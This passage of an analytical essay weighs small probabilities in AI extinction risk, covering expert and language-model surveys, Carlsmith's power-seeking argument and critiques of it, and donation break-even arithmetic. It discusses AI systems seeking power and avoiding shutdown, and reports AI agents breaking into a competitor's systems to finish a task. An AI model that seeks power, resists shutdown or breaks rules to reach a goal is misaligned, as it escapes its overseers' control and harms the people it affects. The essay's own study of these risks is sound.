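Asteroid defence is a weaker example than it looks. Lewis notes that the chance of a "planet killer" impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and that most people are still glad someone is watching. But that is the baseline chance of an impact. The chance that the entire survey would prevent extinction was only about three in ten billion on Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, far below Lewis's threshold. People may have a more ordinary reason to approve of the survey. Newberry puts the chance of being hit by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide at about 1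 in 5,000 per century, and estimates that such an impact would kill 1.9 billion people. With the same 1 in 20 chance that a warning averts the harm, the survey had one chance in 100,000 of saving them. The cost comes to about $31,600 per life, while governments commonly value a life at around $9 million. This argument requires no assumption about the distant future.

Voting comes closest to what a single donor does. A rough rule puts the chance of casting the deciding vote at *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* runs from 1 to 10 depending on how close the election is. In a close election with 20 million voters, *k* is 10 and the chance is one in two million. If the better party would make each of the country's 30 million residents $1,000 better off, or $30 billion in all, a vote for it is worth $15,000 in expectation to the country as a whole, but only a twentieth of a cent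 to the voter. If she is only 60 per cent sure which party is better, subtracting the 40 per cent chance that she is helping the worse one leaves $3,000 for the country, which is still a good return on an hour spent voting.

In a country a quarter of the size, the chance of deciding the election is four times as high, at one in 500,000, but a quarter as many people benefit, so the vote is still worth $15,000. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a million would vote in the small country but not in the large one, although the expected good is the same in both.

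Lewis sees that his threshold has a related problem. By his estimate, crossing a road once without looking carries about an eight in a million risk of serious injury. Someone who crossed this way once a day for 70 years would have nearly a one in five chance of being seriously injured. Almost any sensible precaution can be divided into steps that each seem too small to bother with. Lewis therefore suggests counting a risk if it reaches one in a million "on at least one reasonable way to slice it".

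Whether work on extinction risk passes the one-in-a-million threshold depends on how much spending is assessed together. On Tarsney's figures, the whole $250 billion programme has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, which is ten times the threshold. A gift of $3,500 has a chance of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, about seven orders of magnitude below the threshold. Reaching it would take $25 billion on Tarsney's figures and $10 million on Todd's.

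### The chance that you avert it

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) argues that whether AI safety is a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that you make the difference. People who worry about AI often answer the charge by citing a high "p(doom)", slang for a person's credence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Many researchers put theirs well above 1 per cent, but Thornley argues that this reply fails because it gives the probability of catastrophe, rather than the probability that you make the difference.

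Thornley asks you to imagine that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that he can do this, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a mugging, he answers that it can't be one, since the probability of hell is 50 per cent. The probability of hell is as high as he says, but that is no reason to hand over your wallet, because it has no bearing on whether he can affect the coin.

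Thornley still thinks people are wrong to call AI safety a Pascal's mugging, because an individual's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough to take seriously. He argues that the outcome is far from settled and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence people who in turn influence others.

This shows that the chance is better than one in a bajillion, but Thornley doesn't estimate it, and a short chain of acquaintances can still carry very little influence. If each of the four links has a one in ten chance of passing a view on, the view reaches the leader with probability 10⁻⁴. If each has a one in a hundred chance, the probability is 10⁻⁸. The chance of making a difference is lower still, because the leader must also act on the view and the action must prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise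 have happened. People with the opposite view can also influence the leader through their own acquaintances. A person whose job is to advise a minister or test a company's models has a much shorter chain, so the probability varies enormously between people.

### One person's share and the group's effect

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the argument from a high p(doom) is usually about what society should do. Thornley agreed that the argument works better for society. If the danger is high, it is reasonable to assume that the United States government could do something substantial about it, but much less safe to assume that any given person could.

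Another comment on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* goes further. It imagines a bajillion wallets, each of which adds one bajillionth to the chance of heaven when handed over, so that all of them together make heaven certain. Someone who rejects every payment as a mugging keeps the wallets but ends up in hell with everyone else. The commenter argues that if many small actions add up to a large change, the smallness of each one cannot be a good reason to refuse them all.

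That is the right advice for a group. A government considering the $250 billion programme should use the one in 100,000, not the 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. But an individual controls only her own action, so she has to ask what it would change, given what everyone else is likely to do. She can't take credit for the whole group's effect, because most of it would happen without her. Her effect may also differ from the group's average. If 10,000 people together lower a risk by one percentage point, their average share is one in a million. The next recruit may add less because others have taken the most useful jobs, or more because she has a skill the group lacks.

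The group's effect still matters to her because it shows which kind of small probability she faces. Compare two projects in which her chance of preventing a catastrophe is one in a million. In the first, 10,000 people will very probably lower the risk by a percentage point, and she does one ten-thousandth of the work. In the second, the plan depends entirely on a theory that has one chance in a million of being true. Adding people would help the first project, at least for a while, but not the second, because if the theory is false they all fail together. The stranger in the alley is like the second project, since giving him a thousand more wallets won't help if he has no power over the coin. Voting, aviation safety and most of public health are like the first.

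One person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe can be small for two reasons. The field is large enough that each person's share is small even if the work is going well, and some research programmes depend on ideas that may turn out to be useless for everyone who pursues them. Some of the work may also raise the risk, for example by making dangerous systems more capable. A person who has three chances in a million of averting a catastrophe and two in a million of causing one lowers the risk by only one in a million.

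## Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI

There are no past cases of extinction from AI on which to base an estimate, so researchers have mostly asked people how likely they think it is. The individual estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) range from under 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

In September 2026 several prominent researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 10 per cent or more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that this was his personal view, not the company's, and that he called the risk from today's models low. Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing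 self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, thought a 10 per cent chance within a decade was not unreasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

People who publicly estimate the risk of extinction from AI have usually thought hard about AI, but they are probably more worried than colleagues who don't. Surveys of groups chosen in advance avoid some of this bias.

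### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants as 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. The tournament had four stages of forecasting and debate, and rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

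The median expert put the risk of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20 and 9 per cent. Disagreement was widest on AI. The median specialist put the risk of extinction from AI at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Seven participants put that risk at exactly zero, while one in twenty of the others put it at 37 per cent or more.

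Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, and few participants changed their minds. The organisers then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Again, neither group changed its estimate much. The two groups also looked for questions that would be settled soon and whose answers ought to change their minds. One of the best they found would narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

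The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. This question covers more outcomes than extinction and a longer period, so the groups may still disagree about extinction itself.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI:

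| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had assigned a probability of 24.6 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about it, had underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives reasons to be cautious about placing more trust in the experts' 3 per cent on this basis. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better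 than a rule that predicted no change. Accuracy on these questions also was not associated with any particular view of long-run risk.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave advanced AI more than a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skill in 2025 were mostly right. But predicting test scores is a different skill from predicting whether a more capable system would kill everyone.

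### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. An expected-value calculation that gives every researcher's credence equal weight should use the mean, which is about three times the median.

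The other respondents saw one of two variants. The median was again 5 per cent when the question set a limit of 100 years, and 10 per cent when it specified that the cause would be human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way for AI to bring about such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. The researchers' answers were therefore inconsistent as a group, though no individual need have contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely.

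Wording affects their other forecasts too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years between the median dates for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person and for the full automation of labour.

Critics have also suspected that researchers who were worried about AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group that runs the survey, responds to this concern. The organisers wrote individually to about 20,000 authors, offered payment and did not mention risk in the invitation, and 15 per cent replied. Only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median of 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced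 the result, but it also means that some of the 5 per cent comes from people who had hardly considered the question.

A truly self-selected group gave very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent on nearly the same question before the discussion.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. More recent figures come from a standing panel that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces, with 339 experts who answer new questions in repeated waves. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the organisers asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. They asked for separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable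 assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They are forecasts of catastrophe rather than extinction, and a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity and leave more than seven billion people alive. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for extinction from any cause was about a third of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' median for extinction was a ninth of theirs. If similar ratios hold for AI, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe implies roughly a 1 to 3 per cent chance of extinction.

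The split by scenario also allows a rough estimate of how much the superforecasters' mistake about AI progress might have lowered their figure. Rapid progress raises the experts' figure for 2100 fivefold. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent rose by the same factor, it would be about 2 per cent, close to the AI specialists' 3 per cent.

### Asking the machines

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general version of the researchers' question, word for word. He ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the human researchers.

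If 241 people had reached such similar answers independently, this would be impressive. Independent errors tend to cancel, so an average over many judges is more reliable than any one of them. Errors that the judges share do not cancel. For *n* judges whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of *r* with one another, the average is only as good as that of this many independent judges:

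*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With a correlation of one half, which is purely an illustration, 241 models are worth about two.

Kauk gives good reasons to expect a high correlation. Developers train their models on overlapping text, which may include the survey question and its published answers, and then adjust them by similar methods. In 18 per cent of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The 10 per cent therefore probably reflects what people have written.

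More expensive AI models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates of the risk. A typical model's estimate rose from 7 per cent at the lowest prices to 13.2 per cent at the highest. That could mean that more capable models assess the danger more accurately, or only that they were trained on different text. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher.

### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

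Most of these surveys ask for a percentage, and the format can change the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for a percentage, their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5 per cent, or one in 20. Another group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their median was one in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

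Both the examples and the format were different for the second group, so the test does not show which caused the drop. Either way, an estimate that can change by almost six orders of magnitude is very weak evidence of what the public believes.

The answer format might sway experts too, but AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5 per cent when they meant something minute. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole number would put 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many researchers also gave 10 per cent or more, and they are very unlikely to have meant a tiny number. If the format had misled people, those who had thought a lot about the subject would probably have given lower figures, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher.

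These arguments are reasonable, but they do not replace running the same experiment on AI researchers. Examples can also push estimates towards familiar numbers. Participants in the 2022 tournament were given background material on AI that listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 per cent.

### What each number is a probability of

Set side by side, the main results look more comparable than they are:

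| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the follow-up | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Panel of experts, 2026 | More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2100 | 2% or 10% |
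| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| Concerned experts in the follow-up | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |

Disempowerment covers much more than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of any real influence over civilisation's future and of any realistic way to regain it. People could still live comfortably in such a world. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction also has to explain why scattered populations in very different circumstances would all die out.

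Many people doubt that step. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, the computer scientist Eric Xing, who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a lethal virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. AI Impacts acknowledges that its respondents may have been thinking of outcomes other than extinction, and some said so in their comments. Their 5 per cent is therefore an estimate of existential risk from AI, and the risk of extinction alone could be much smaller.

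The word "catastrophe" is even looser. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, uses it for outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have more than a 10 per cent chance of causing such an outcome within five years. Covid-19 passed both thresholds without bringing humanity close to extinction.

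The period an estimate covers also matters. A 10 per cent risk per decade would add up to more than 50 per cent by 2100 if it stayed constant. Few people expect it to, since much of the risk may come in the few years when AI first overtakes humans. Even so, Hubinger's 10 per cent for one decade is a more alarming estimate than 10 per cent for the rest of the century.

Forecasts can also understate the baseline risk, which is the risk if nobody did anything more, because respondents take future precautions into account. Some of the 2026 panel, for example, expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If a researcher believes that the baseline risk is 20 per cent and that future efforts will remove three-quarters of it, she should forecast 5 per cent. The more faith respondents have in future safety work, the more their forecasts understate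 the baseline.

### Too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities this unreliable. Much of the evidence supports them. Nobody can derive the probabilities from an observed frequency or a tested model, months of debate did not bring informed people's estimates closer together, and small changes in a question's wording can change the answers substantially.

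Later events may not do much to show which estimates are right either. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof. If humanity survives to 2036, that won't refute a forecast that gave extinction by then a 10 per cent chance, because it also gave survival a 90 per cent chance.

AI Impacts replies that policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government that lets a technology develop quickly is betting that the harm will be small, even if it never writes down a probability. Where no trustworthy model exists, the stated guesses of many informed people may be better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. The surveys also show that some people who work in AI are worried, contrary to a common belief. AI Impacts accepts that the figures are rough and thinks they should often lead to further study before anyone acts on the exact numbers.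 Ord, who put existential risk from AI at about one in ten over the coming century, also warns against treating such figures as precise.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are too unreliable to settle any policy whose merits depend on whether the risk is 3 per cent or 10. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as easily as too high, so their objection gives no reason to act as if the risk were zero. Some precautions require so little that they are worth taking even if the risk is half a per cent. Narayanan does not reject AI forecasting altogether, since he co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

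### Would AI seek power?

A different way to judge the risk is to examine the argument for it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version has six steps, and the catastrophe it describes happens only if all of them hold by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the right goals are much harder to build than systems with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
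4. Some of the systems with wrong goals seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This grows until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the usual support for the third and fourth steps, which is the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will all pursue it. He replies that agents do not pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

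An argument that AI could cause extinction has to show more than that AI goals will be slightly wrong. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal but be harmless. Researchers have found worse errors, such as a program trained to open chests with keys that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests, though the program was very simple. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused, giving the right moral reasons.

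Alexander Turner and colleagues have tried to prove mathematically that AI will tend to seek power. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a reward, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. Suppose one move leads to more possible futures than another. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour that move as favour the other. Shutdown leaves the agent no options, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

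Thorstad objects that "power" here means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent trying to save the whales would seek that too. The theorem also has an odd consequence if the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland has plenty of options, so by the same reasoning most shuffles favour going there. If real agents would go there, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting options is a poor guide to what it will do.

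His last objection is that real agents don't get their values by shuffling, since upbringing shapes a person's values and training shapes an AI system's. A person who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding more crimes to the list increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit one.

This is a strong criticism of the theorem, but the conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. A model that gives the right answer in a chat may behave differently when it has a task to finish. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a competitor's systems to finish a problem they were working on. This shows that capable systems can break rules in pursuit of a goal, much as the bank robber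 would. It is still far from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad could fairly say that the largest step still lacks an argument.

Not all of the risk depends on AI that seeks power. Sienicki and Sienicki describe other routes to catastrophe, including people who misuse a system that works exactly as intended, careless organisations, and competitors who rush unsafe systems into use. They give no probability for any of these and say that each step on each route needs its own evidence. If Thorstad's criticism succeeds, it is therefore a reason to lower an estimate that relied on power-seeking, by an amount that depends on how much of the estimated risk came from power-seeking. A tenfold cut to the researchers' 5 per cent would still leave a risk of one in 200.

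### How large the baseline risk is

Most published medians for extinction from AI, or for something close to it, lie between a fraction of one per cent and about 10 per cent. The surveys can't establish where in that range the true risk lies, and the respondents could all be wrong in the same direction. But risks of this size are much larger than the tiny probabilities that worry decision theorists. Even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent, about one in 830, is more than a thousand times Lewis's threshold of one in a million. Of the results here, only the public's answers in odds fall below that threshold, and the same public gave one in 20 when asked for a percentage. If an argument about AI involves minute probabilities, that is because one action can reduce the risk only slightly.

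## Using rough numbers as aids to thought

Nobody has measured how much a particular grant, career or law lowers the risk of extinction, and many of the people who publish estimates of this say so. They defend their numbers as rough aids to thinking. In their view, a figure like 10⁻⁸ is useful if it puts a quantity in roughly the right range, shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and makes up for people's poor sense of scale.

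### Ord's orders of magnitude

The best-known example is Ord's table of existential risks. Ord estimates the risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. He tells readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective or precise. He means them "to show the right order of magnitude", and each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

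These two warnings mean nearly the same thing. Rounding a number to the nearest power of ten changes it by a factor of at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI therefore stands for anything between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 3.

That is still a confident claim when the median estimates of informed groups range from 0.12 to 20 per cent. Ord is probably describing how far his own view might move. He also considers a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 100, and thinks the two of them disagree less than it seems. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 99. Evidence eleven times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't would change them to 11 to 99, a probability of 1 in 10. Ord adds that either figure would make AI a global priority.

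The table is more reliable for some comparisons than for others. Its estimates for AI and nuclear war differ by a factor of 100, so errors of a factor of 3 in each cannot reverse their order. Those for nuclear war and natural pandemics differ by only a factor of 10, so the same errors in opposite directions could make them almost equal.

### Bad guesses and good arithmetic

People are often insensitive to scale. In one experiment, they were willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Writing the numbers down at least lets people see the problem.

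Calculating with a rough guess can give a better answer than intuition. Suppose 1 per cent of women who go for breast screening have cancer, the scan detects 80 per cent of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of those test positive, along with about 950 healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive scan has cancer is therefore 80 in 1,030, or 7.8 per cent. When researchers ask doctors for this probability, most answer about 80 per cent. A doctor who misremembers the 1 per cent as 3 per cent, but does the sum properly, gets about 20 per cent, which is much closer to the right answer.

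The doctors' hunch fails because they combine the numbers badly, even though they roughly know the numbers themselves. With extinction, it is easy to multiply a risk reduction by a number of lives, but hard to know which numbers to use.

### The dispute over 10⁻⁶⁶

In the summer of 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at the news site Vox, went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of them wanted to talk about AI. When Matthews raised doubts, he was commonly told that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk from AI mattered more than global poverty, because 10⁵² future people were at stake (reprinted in Ball, 2021, *My expected value is bigger than yours*).

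Matthews replied that this logic could justify almost anything. If a wizard asked for $10 to cast a spell that will save humanity, by that logic anyone who thought there was a tiny chance the spell would work should pay, because Matthews calculates that the payment would save an expected 10³² lives.

Matthews also objected to the probabilities themselves, which he called "literally just made up". Giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, might cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 10⁻¹⁷. Multiplied by 10⁵² lives, that is an expected 10³⁵ lives saved, which makes the donation brilliant. But it might cut the chance by only 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save practically no one. Matthews had no faith that anyone could tell which figure was right, even though the value of the donation depends on it.

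The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought that people could tell. Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, argues that "nothing is ever 10^-66" and offers a story for comparison. A researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air. A meteorite hits him and knocks him onto a roof, and terrorists blow up the building. A newspaper lands on his face with the news that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and that he has won the lottery for the second week running. Alexander gives each event a rough probability and multiplies them:

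10⁻¹² × 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁵ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻⁶⁵

Anyone who takes 10⁻⁶⁶ seriously must therefore think that all this is ten times as likely to happen as a $1,000 donation is to help avert a disaster. Alexander concludes that Matthews did not really believe his own number, but felt that the donation wouldn't do much and wrote down a lot of zeroes to express that.

The calculation is crude. The first three figures are chances per second, and the 10⁻⁴ for an election between Trump and Sanders looks far too low in hindsight, since Trump won the Republican nomination the next year and Sanders came second for the Democratic one. But changing that figure to one in a hundred only raises the result to 10⁻⁶³, so Alexander's point still holds. People can check invented numbers against events whose probabilities they roughly know, and some of the numbers turn out to be implausible.

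Others replied that the case for AI safety does not depend on tiny probabilities. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) bases the case on a high risk of disaster if nobody acts, and says MIRI would work on something else if it thought disaster very unlikely. Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Bostrom had told the conference that people had a "low" probability of making a difference, and several listeners thought he meant that an AI catastrophe was improbable. He explained to MIRI that he meant any one audience member's chance of saving the world, and compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

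### What survives of the objection

Alexander shows that 10⁻⁶⁶ is a silly estimate, but not that 10⁻¹⁷ is a good one or that anyone knows the right figure to within a factor of a million. A commenter on another reply, Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), defended Matthews by arguing that 10⁻⁶⁶ was only an example and that his real complaint was that one tiny probability seemed as reasonable as another.

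Carey had argued that Matthews mistook deep uncertainty for deep scepticism. Someone who has no idea whether AI research will lead to disaster should not express that uncertainty by choosing a probability near zero. The same point holds mathematically. A person who thinks 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻⁶⁶ are equally likely to be the right probability should use their average, 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. That is half the larger figure, so being unable to rule out the smaller one hardly matters.

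An average can also come almost entirely from the most optimistic guess, which may have the least evidence behind it. Suppose the same person adds one chance in a thousand that the donation cuts the risk by 10⁻¹⁰. The average becomes some 20,000 times higher, at about 10⁻¹³. Formal corrections for this sort of error exist, but they require some idea of how unreliable the guess is.

Alexander's comparison also leaves out the possibility that a donation raises the risk. Matthews suggested in 2015 that work on AI safety might lead to more AI research and so bring the danger closer. Carey answers that the work also includes politics, strategy and forecasting, and that it would be odd if every approach raised the risk. This is a good answer for the field as a whole, but a donor to a single project still has to ask whether that project helps.

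### Matthews's retraction

In April 2026 Matthews took back his dismissal of AI, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was now "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". In 2015 he had feared that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting a promising movement from poor people and animals. Since then, Chris Olah, whom he met at the conference, had more or less founded the study of what goes on inside neural networks and had co-founded Anthropic. Another attendee, Buck Shlegeris, had started the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

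Matthews says he was wrong because he assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and because he distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He now gives more credit to the people who saw AI coming, and notes that their shorter-range forecasts have also done well. In 2024 one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. When Matthews wrote, the actual figure was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion.

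His concession has limits. He says his mistake was not that he failed to adopt these people's exact view of the dangers, which they disagreed about among themselves then and still do. He continues to think speculation about the distant future is full of difficulties, even though it worked "shockingly well" in this case. He now works for the former Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders, so he is no longer an outside critic.

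Matthews doesn't return to 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻⁶⁶ in the essay, and the rise of AI could not settle which figure is right. It shows that powerful AI was much more likely than he supposed, which should raise anyone's estimate of a risk that depends on powerful AI. It doesn't show that AI will cause extinction, let alone how much a $1,000 donation in 2015 changed the chance. But it does count against giving an outcome a tiny probability because it sounds like science fiction.

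### Break-even analysis

A donor can make some use of rough numbers without claiming to know the risk reduction. She starts from the alternative use of the money and works out how large the reduction would have to be:

break-even reduction = lives the money would save elsewhere ÷ lives that extinction would cost

Suppose a foundation has $1 million. At $3,500 per life, the best public health programmes would save about 286 people with it. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the break-even reduction is:

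286 ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁸

If extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, and those count in full, it is:

286 ÷ 10¹⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

The foundation doesn't need to know exactly how much its grant would reduce the risk. It needs to know whether the reduction is above or below the threshold. The three estimates of cost-effectiveness from earlier give these results, if every dollar does as much as the average one:

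| Estimate | Reduction from $1 million | If 8 billion lives count | If 10¹⁶ lives count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, extinction risk in general | 10⁻⁷ | Nearly 3 times the threshold | Over 3 million times the threshold |
| Tarsney, health systems | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | Too small by a factor of 900 | 1,400 times the threshold |
| Greaves and MacAskill, asteroid survey | 5 × 10⁻¹² | Too small by a factor of 8,000 | Over 150 times the threshold |

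If the future lives count, the grant would still beat public health even if all three estimates were a hundred times too high. If they don't, only Todd's guess passes the threshold, and it does so by a factor of less than 3, which means little for such a rough guess. Counting years of life instead of lives would shrink that margin by roughly doubling the first threshold, because malaria nets mostly save young children, who may have about twice as many years ahead of them as the average person.

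In the table, Todd's and Tarsney's estimates differ by a factor of 2,500, but counting future lives lowers the threshold by a factor of more than a million. So two people who argue about a grant's effectiveness may actually disagree about the ethics of counting future lives.

Few people have any sense of whether a $1 million grant could meet a threshold of lowering the risk by 4 × 10⁻⁸, so it helps to scale the figures up. The same rate gives a reduction of one percentage point for $280 billion, and someone who knows the field may have a view on whether that much money could bring the risk of extinction from AI down from 5 per cent to 4. A particular grant might do much better or worse than that average.

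The same method shows when Matthews's worry matters. His $1,000 would save about 0.29 lives if it went to public health. With 10⁵² lives at stake, donating it to MIRI breaks even at a risk reduction of 3 × 10⁻⁵³. A reduction of 10⁻¹⁷ is 35 orders of magnitude above that threshold, so even a very rough estimate is enough. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the threshold rises to 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the same 10⁻¹⁷ reduction, which Matthews said would make the donation brilliant, would do less good than malaria nets. Stories about tornadoes and meteorites are too rough to distinguish 10⁻¹⁶ from 10⁻¹⁸, which lie on opposite sides of this threshold. His objection is therefore weak against the largest estimates of the number of future lives and strong against the most modest one, although the largest estimates are also the most speculative.

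### When rough numbers help and when they mislead

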